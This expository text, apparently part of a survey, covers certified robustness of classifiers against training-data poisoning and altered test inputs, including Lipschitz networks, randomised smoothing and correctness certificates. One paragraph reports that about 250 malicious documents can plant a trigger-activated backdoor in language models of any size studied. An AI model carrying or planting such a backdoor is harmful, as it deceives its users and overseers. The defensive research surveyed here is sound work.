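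The certificates for individual classifiers rely on the fact that an infinitely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between examples. With two classes and strong regularisation, the prediction is a vote of all training examples, weighted by their similarity to the test point. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the most influential labels first, so counting the flips needed to change the prediction gives the exact tolerance. This is close to nearest-neighbour voting, with the network's architecture determining how similarity is measured.

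On CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images kept their predicted label under any 219 training-label flips with 10 partitions, but only under any 173 with 1,000 partitions. On MNIST, the median fell from 356 flips with 12 partitions to 82 with 1,200. A single unpartitioned network still had some certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, whereas Levine and Feizi's method had certified nothing beyond 500. In distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, a single model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best partitioned version had dropped to zero. Using many small partitions may therefore lose much of the robustness of a well-regularised model.

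These certificates cover only label flips and assume that the images are genuine, including those used to compute the features. They are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The output of a finite network whose narrowest layer has w units can differ from that of an infinitely wide one by an amount on the order of (ln w)/√w.

Certificates for ordinary gradient training are harder to compute because each poisoned example can influence every later training step. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tests a method that tracks a range of possible values for each parameter. In one experiment, a network was fine-tuned to detect drusen, deposits under the retina, using batches of 6,000 scans. At about 600 wrong labels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning, so there was no longer any guarantee that fine-tuning had helped. About 500 poisoned scans had the same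 effect when the images were slightly changed instead of the labels.

The tracked ranges can include parameter values that no attack could produce. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by describing the whole training run as one optimisation problem and searching for the worst attack. Their experiments used only small linear models. On a synthetic dataset with 100 training points, they could prove within an hour that they had found the worst attack only for budgets below six flips. Earlier methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% on these small problems. The exact results apply only to one random initialisation and one order of the training data.

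Large pretrained models can supply most of the information that a small training set lacks. One version of Lai and colleagues' method assumes that the attacker has a single poisoning budget for all test images. With four poisoned examples, it reached 94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS, compared with 37% for FCert. This is consistent with the idea that learners that need less data tolerate more poison.

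Like the nearest-neighbour certificates, all of these prove that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Hanneke and colleagues point out that the error rate under attack is still at most the error rate without an attack plus the share of unstable predictions. If a classifier is wrong on 8% of messages after clean training and 5% of its predictions are unstable, an attacker can raise the error rate to at most 13%. A provider could estimate this limit from trusted test data, but would not learn which stable predictions are wrong.

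Ordinary training of large language models can fall far short of these guarantees. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input activates. The number was the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger one trained on over 20 times as much data. The Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests a possible reason. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, adding more clean text provides no examples of how to respond to it, so n is effectively unlimited and a larger training set need not tolerate more poison.

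## When the test input itself is altered

An attacker who cannot touch the training data can still change the message. A spammer might write "fr3e" instead of "free", or paste in a few paragraphs of ordinary business prose. Most certificates against such test-time attacks bound a distance to the trained model's decision boundary, much as the local margin does, but certifying that a prediction is correct requires the boundary of the target function.

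### The model's boundary and the true one

Suppose a spam filter looks only at the percentage of suspicious words in an email. In the uncorrupted training data, that percentage is at most 4% for legitimate emails and at least 6% for spam. The trained filter puts its boundary at 5%, but the true boundary is at 5.9%.

An email with 7.5% is 2.5 percentage points from the filter's boundary. Anyone who knows the filter can compute this distance, called the certified radius, and certify that no smaller change to the email will alter the prediction. This is a stability certificate for changes to the input instead of the training data.

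An email with 5.5% also gets a valid certificate, with a radius of 0.5, but the filter wrongly labels this legitimate email "spam". Stability can even be a fault when a change to the email also changes its true label. An email that goes from 5.5% to 6.2% becomes spam, so a filter that gives both versions the same label must be wrong about one of them.

A user who knew the distance to the true boundary could tell whether the filter is right, but nobody can compute that distance from the trained filter, so the user has to assume something about it, as with the local margin.

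### Dividing the score by a Lipschitz constant

Many classifiers compute a score f(x) and predict one label if it is positive and the other if it is negative. If K is a Lipschitz constant of f, a change of size r in the input changes the score by at most Kr. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

|f(x)| / K.

With a score of 1.2 and K = 3, the certified radius is 0.4. With more than two labels, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up replaces |f(x)|, as described in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). K must then limit how fast this gap can change. If K instead limits how fast the whole list of scores can change, measured by Euclidean length, the gap can change by up to √2 × K per unit of input change, so with K = 3 a gap of 1.2 gives a radius of only 0.28.

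A small valid K is hard to find for a neural network. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. The certified radius is then a quarter of what it could be, and each further pair of such layers divides it by four again.

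Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid most of this loss by building the network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances, so each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Earlier networks of this type were mostly small, partly because keeping the matrices orthogonal during training took a lot of computation. LipNeXt updates them directly within the set of orthogonal matrices and scales to 2 billion parameters. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of this research, point out that once such a network is trained, certifying a prediction takes no more computation than making it, which is a single forward pass.

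### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, even one with no useful Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and predicts the most common label. If that label has probability p > 1/2 under the noise, the vote cannot change for any alteration with a Euclidean length below

σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019.

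The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary. If a fraction p = 0.9 of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the input, or 0.64 when σ = 0.5. An attacker must move the input that far to change the vote. The method is also a Lipschitz certificate, because Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ.

In practice, p has to be estimated by sampling. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies of an image are labeled "cat", we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.90. The certificate can therefore fail with a probability of at most 0.1%, whereas a Lipschitz certificate is deterministic. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude only that p ≥ 0.9993 at that confidence level, which gives a radius of about 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

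More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image, and proves that the certificate remains valid if this choice stays the same throughout the certified ball. The final radius is the smaller of the radius for the choice of noise and the radius for the label.

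*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods for alterations measured by Euclidean length. The table shows their certified accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy here is the share of images that are labeled correctly and have a large enough certified radius.

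| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at radius 0.14 | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | – | 52.4% | 0% |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 56.0% | – | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | – | 48.0% | 17.0% |

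The zero for σ = 0.5 follows from the sampling limit of 1.6. Smoothing clearly leads at radius 1, but the smoothed classifiers here build on large pretrained models and need thousands of predictions per image. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each took over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two GPU-minutes per image.

These radii are small. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. An alteration of length 1 spread evenly over them changes each value by 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image.

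Like the stability certificates for poisoned data, these certificates do not show that the label of a new image is correct.

### A correctness certificate for altered inputs

Balcan and colleagues (2023) extend correctness certificates to test-time attacks. They assume that the training data are clean and that the target function belongs to a known hypothesis class. Given an input z, which an attacker may have produced by altering an original x, the learner outputs a label and a reliability radius η. The label must be correct whenever z is less than η away from x. A radius of 0 means that the label is correct if nobody has altered the input, and −1 means that the learner abstains.

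Which label is correct for an altered input depends on the application. If an attacker edits a legitimate email until it really is spam, a spam filter should label the edited email as spam. When the correct label is that of the altered input z itself, the learner can use the ordinary agreement region, where all classifiers that fit the training data give the same label. Any label it certifies there is the true label of z, regardless of the original input, so the reliability radius is infinite.

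In other applications, the learner has to recover the label of the original. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, a car should still recognise a stop sign. The learner doesn't know x, only that it lies somewhere in a ball around z. Balcan and colleagues prove that the optimal learner certifies z at radius η exactly when two conditions hold:

- All classifiers that fit the training data agree with one another at every point within η of z.
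- The label they agree on is the same throughout this ball.

The classifiers must agree throughout the ball, not only at z, because any point in it could be the original input x. If two of them disagreed at x, the learner would not know its label. The second condition excludes balls that contain a known boundary. In such a ball, the classifiers agree on the label of every point, but the points don't all have the same label, so the learner can't determine the label of x without knowing where x was.

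In the example with suspicious words, let the class contain every rule that flags emails above some threshold. The rules that fit the data have thresholds between 4% and 6%, so they all label emails with 6% or more as spam. An email that arrives with 7.5% therefore has a reliability radius of 1.5 points, while the trained filter's certified radius is 2.5 points. The difference matters if the original was the legitimate email with 5.5%. The alteration of 2 points is then outside the reliability radius but within the certified radius, so the filter gives both versions the same label, which is wrong for the original.

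The attacker's motives can make some predictions easier to certify. Loan applicants have no reason to alter an application that the bank should approve. If the learner knows that the application it received, z, deserves rejection, the original must have deserved rejection too. Balcan and colleagues show that agreement at z is then enough to certify a rejection, but certifying an approval still requires agreement over the whole ball.

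### How many originals stay certified

An attacker can also try to move an input to a place where the learner abstains. Balcan and colleagues therefore ask which originals keep a reliability radius of at least η₂ after any alteration of size up to η₁. For linear separators through the origin and isotropic log-concave data, which vary by one standard deviation in every direction, the share of such originals is at least

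1 − 2(η₁ + η₂) − (a term of order √d × ε, up to logarithms),

where d is the dimension and ε the sampling error. The first loss arises because an original must be at least η₁ + η₂ from the true boundary, and a band of that width on both sides contains at most 2(η₁ + η₂) of the data.

To recover the original's label after an attack of size η, the learner needs a reliability radius larger than η, so both terms have to be about η. With a large enough sample, at least about 80% of originals keep a useful certificate when alterations are at most 0.05 standard deviations, and at least about 60% do when alterations are at most 0.1 standard deviations. If the learner only has to label the input as received, these guarantees rise to about 90% and 80%.

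To compute the radius for linear separators, the learner has to find the nearest point at which two separators that fit the data disagree. Balcan and colleagues describe this as a linearly constrained quadratic program, but one constraint in their formula multiplies several unknowns, which ordinary quadratic programming does not allow. They leave efficient methods for neural networks as an open problem.

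### When the test distribution changes

Inputs can also change without an attacker, for instance when a hospital uses a classifier trained on another hospital's patients. A correctness certificate remains valid because its proof does not depend on how likely the input is. It can hold even if the old and new inputs do not overlap. The shift changes only the share of inputs that receive certificates.

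To bound this share, Balcan and colleagues introduce the P→Q disagreement coefficient, where P is the training distribution and Q the test distribution. Take all classifiers in the class that differ from the target function on at most a share r of P, and measure how much of Q lies where they disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this disputed share to r, over all r ≥ ε. It describes a class of classifiers around the target function, whereas the complexity measures of the earlier sections score a single classifier. With as large a sample, up to constants, as the 2022 bound requires for a sampling error ε and a failure probability δ, the expected certified share of Q is at least

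1 − coefficient × ε − δ.

Suppose the class consists of thresholds on a line, the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true threshold is 0.5. Classifiers that differ from the target function on at most a share r of training inputs have thresholds within r of 0.5, so they disagree with one another only on an interval of length 2r. Without any shift, the coefficient is 2. If the test inputs are instead uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, the same interval contains a share 10r of them, and the coefficient is 10. With ε = δ = 0.01, the guaranteed share falls from 97% to 89%, because more of the test inputs lie near the true threshold.

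### Wide margins and average error

A model's distance to its own boundary cannot prove a single prediction correct, but it may still be evidence about average accuracy. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, define the class stability S of a classifier as its average distance from an input to its own boundary. They consider a finite set of classifiers that all have a stability above S, and data that satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which smooth functions rarely stray far from their average. For n examples in d dimensions, their bound on the gap between training error and true error contains the term

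(1/S) × √(p / (nd)), up to a constant,

where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers and roughly corresponds to the number of parameters. A large model can therefore still generalise well if its margins are wide.

The same bound also limits the stability of small models. If the labels are noisy and a model with p parameters fits them better than any rule in the class could on new data, its stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)) or 1/√d, whichever is larger. Von Berg and colleagues conclude that a model needs on the order of nd parameters to fit such data with high stability. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million.

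However, if inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, one of the paper's examples of isoperimetry, no classifier that splits them in half can have an average margin above about 0.8/√d. For d = 3,072, that limit is 0.014, no matter how many parameters the model has. Extra parameters can help produce wide margins only if the data allow them, for example because each class forms its own cluster. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures of distributions, which would include such clusters.

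In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained networks of increasing width until each fitted at least 99% of the training labels. They estimated stability by attacking each input with larger and larger alterations until the prediction changed. This can overestimate the smallest alteration needed, because an attack may miss it. They also computed a lower bound, the average score gap divided by a Lipschitz constant. Both measures rose with width and followed the same trend as test accuracy, while the usual measures based on weight size did not. Despite the rise in stability, the fully connected networks reached only about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

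*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) directly bounds the average error under attack, where an input counts as an error if any permitted alteration makes the learner mislabel it. The result assumes that the class contains rules that are almost never wrong in this sense. If the attacker can move inputs by up to η, the true boundary must then be at least η from nearly every input, so the proof also relies on an assumption about the target's margin.

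The obvious method is to choose a classifier that makes the fewest errors on all permitted alterations of the training examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had shown in 2019 that this can fail however much data the learner has, even for a class with VC dimension 1. Montasser now trains many such classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. With n examples and VC dimension D, the error under attack is at most of order

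(D + ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The previous bound on the number of examples grew exponentially with D. The new one does not depend on the number of input features or on how many alterations the attacker can choose from.

Voting helps because an attacker has to use the same altered message against every classifier. Suppose each of 100 classifiers gets one slightly altered version of a message wrong, but the version is different for each classifier. The attacker can fool any one of them, but no altered message fools more than one, so the correct answer still wins the vote 99 to 1.

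The number of classifiers has to grow with the dual VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of classifiers for which every possible pattern of answers occurs at some input. It equals D for linear classifiers, but it can be as high as 2^(D+1) − 1, or 2,047 for D = 10. Montasser proves that a learner that can access the class only through training runs can fail on some problems if it uses fewer runs than this, even with unlimited data. Like the bounds on average error under poisoning, this result does not identify which predictions are correct.

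### Poisoned data and altered inputs together

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data and later adds a trigger to the test input. *RAB* (2020) was an early provable defence. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) defines the certificate from such a defence as a guarantee that poisoning up to a certain size does not affect the prediction for an input that contains the trigger. However, the trigger might still change the prediction of a model trained on clean data, as any other alteration to the input might.

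*FullCert* (2024) certifies a neural network's training and inference together. One way to do this is to track ranges. Suppose poisoning can move a model's only weight between 1.8 and 2.2, and an attacker can move the input between 0.9 and 1.1. Their product then lies between 1.62 and 2.42. If the model flags everything above 1.5, it flags this input under every combination of the two attacks. *Abstract Gradient Training* computes such ranges for the weights, but both it and Sosnin and colleagues' exact method assume that the attacker changes only the training data.

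Joint certificates of this kind prove stability. They assume attacks of limited size and use no complexity measure for the target function. The correctness certificates discussed so far each cover only one type of attack. Balcan and colleagues' 2022 learner and those of Blum and Saless require an unaltered test input, and the 2023 learner requires clean training data.

The two proofs are easy to combine, though. Suppose all classifiers with complexity at most c and at most b mistakes on the observed training set give the same label throughout a ball of radius η around the observed input. Then the original input has that label too, provided at most b training examples are corrupt, the target function has complexity at most c, and the alteration was smaller than η.

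The number of decision changes works well as a complexity measure when the test input is altered. In the example with ten training points, a budget of 1 and at most one decision change certify "+" for every input up to 6. An input received as 4.4 therefore remains certified for any alteration smaller than 1.6.

For the local margin, the user must make an assumption about the original input, which nobody has seen. Suppose b+1 training examples labeled "spam" lie within a distance D of the message as received, and the attacker has moved the message by less than η. These examples are all less than D + η from the original, so the original is spam if it was at least that far from the true boundary. This adds little difficulty for a message with 500 nearly identical spam reports within 0.01. Allowing for alterations of up to 0.2 raises the required margin from 0.01 to 0.21.

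With sparser data, allowing for alterations can make certification much harder. If the user assumes a margin of 0.5 and the message may have been altered by up to 0.2, the b+1 examples must lie within 0.3 of the received message instead of 0.5. For uniform data in ten dimensions, only about 0.6% as many examples lie within 0.3 as within 0.5.
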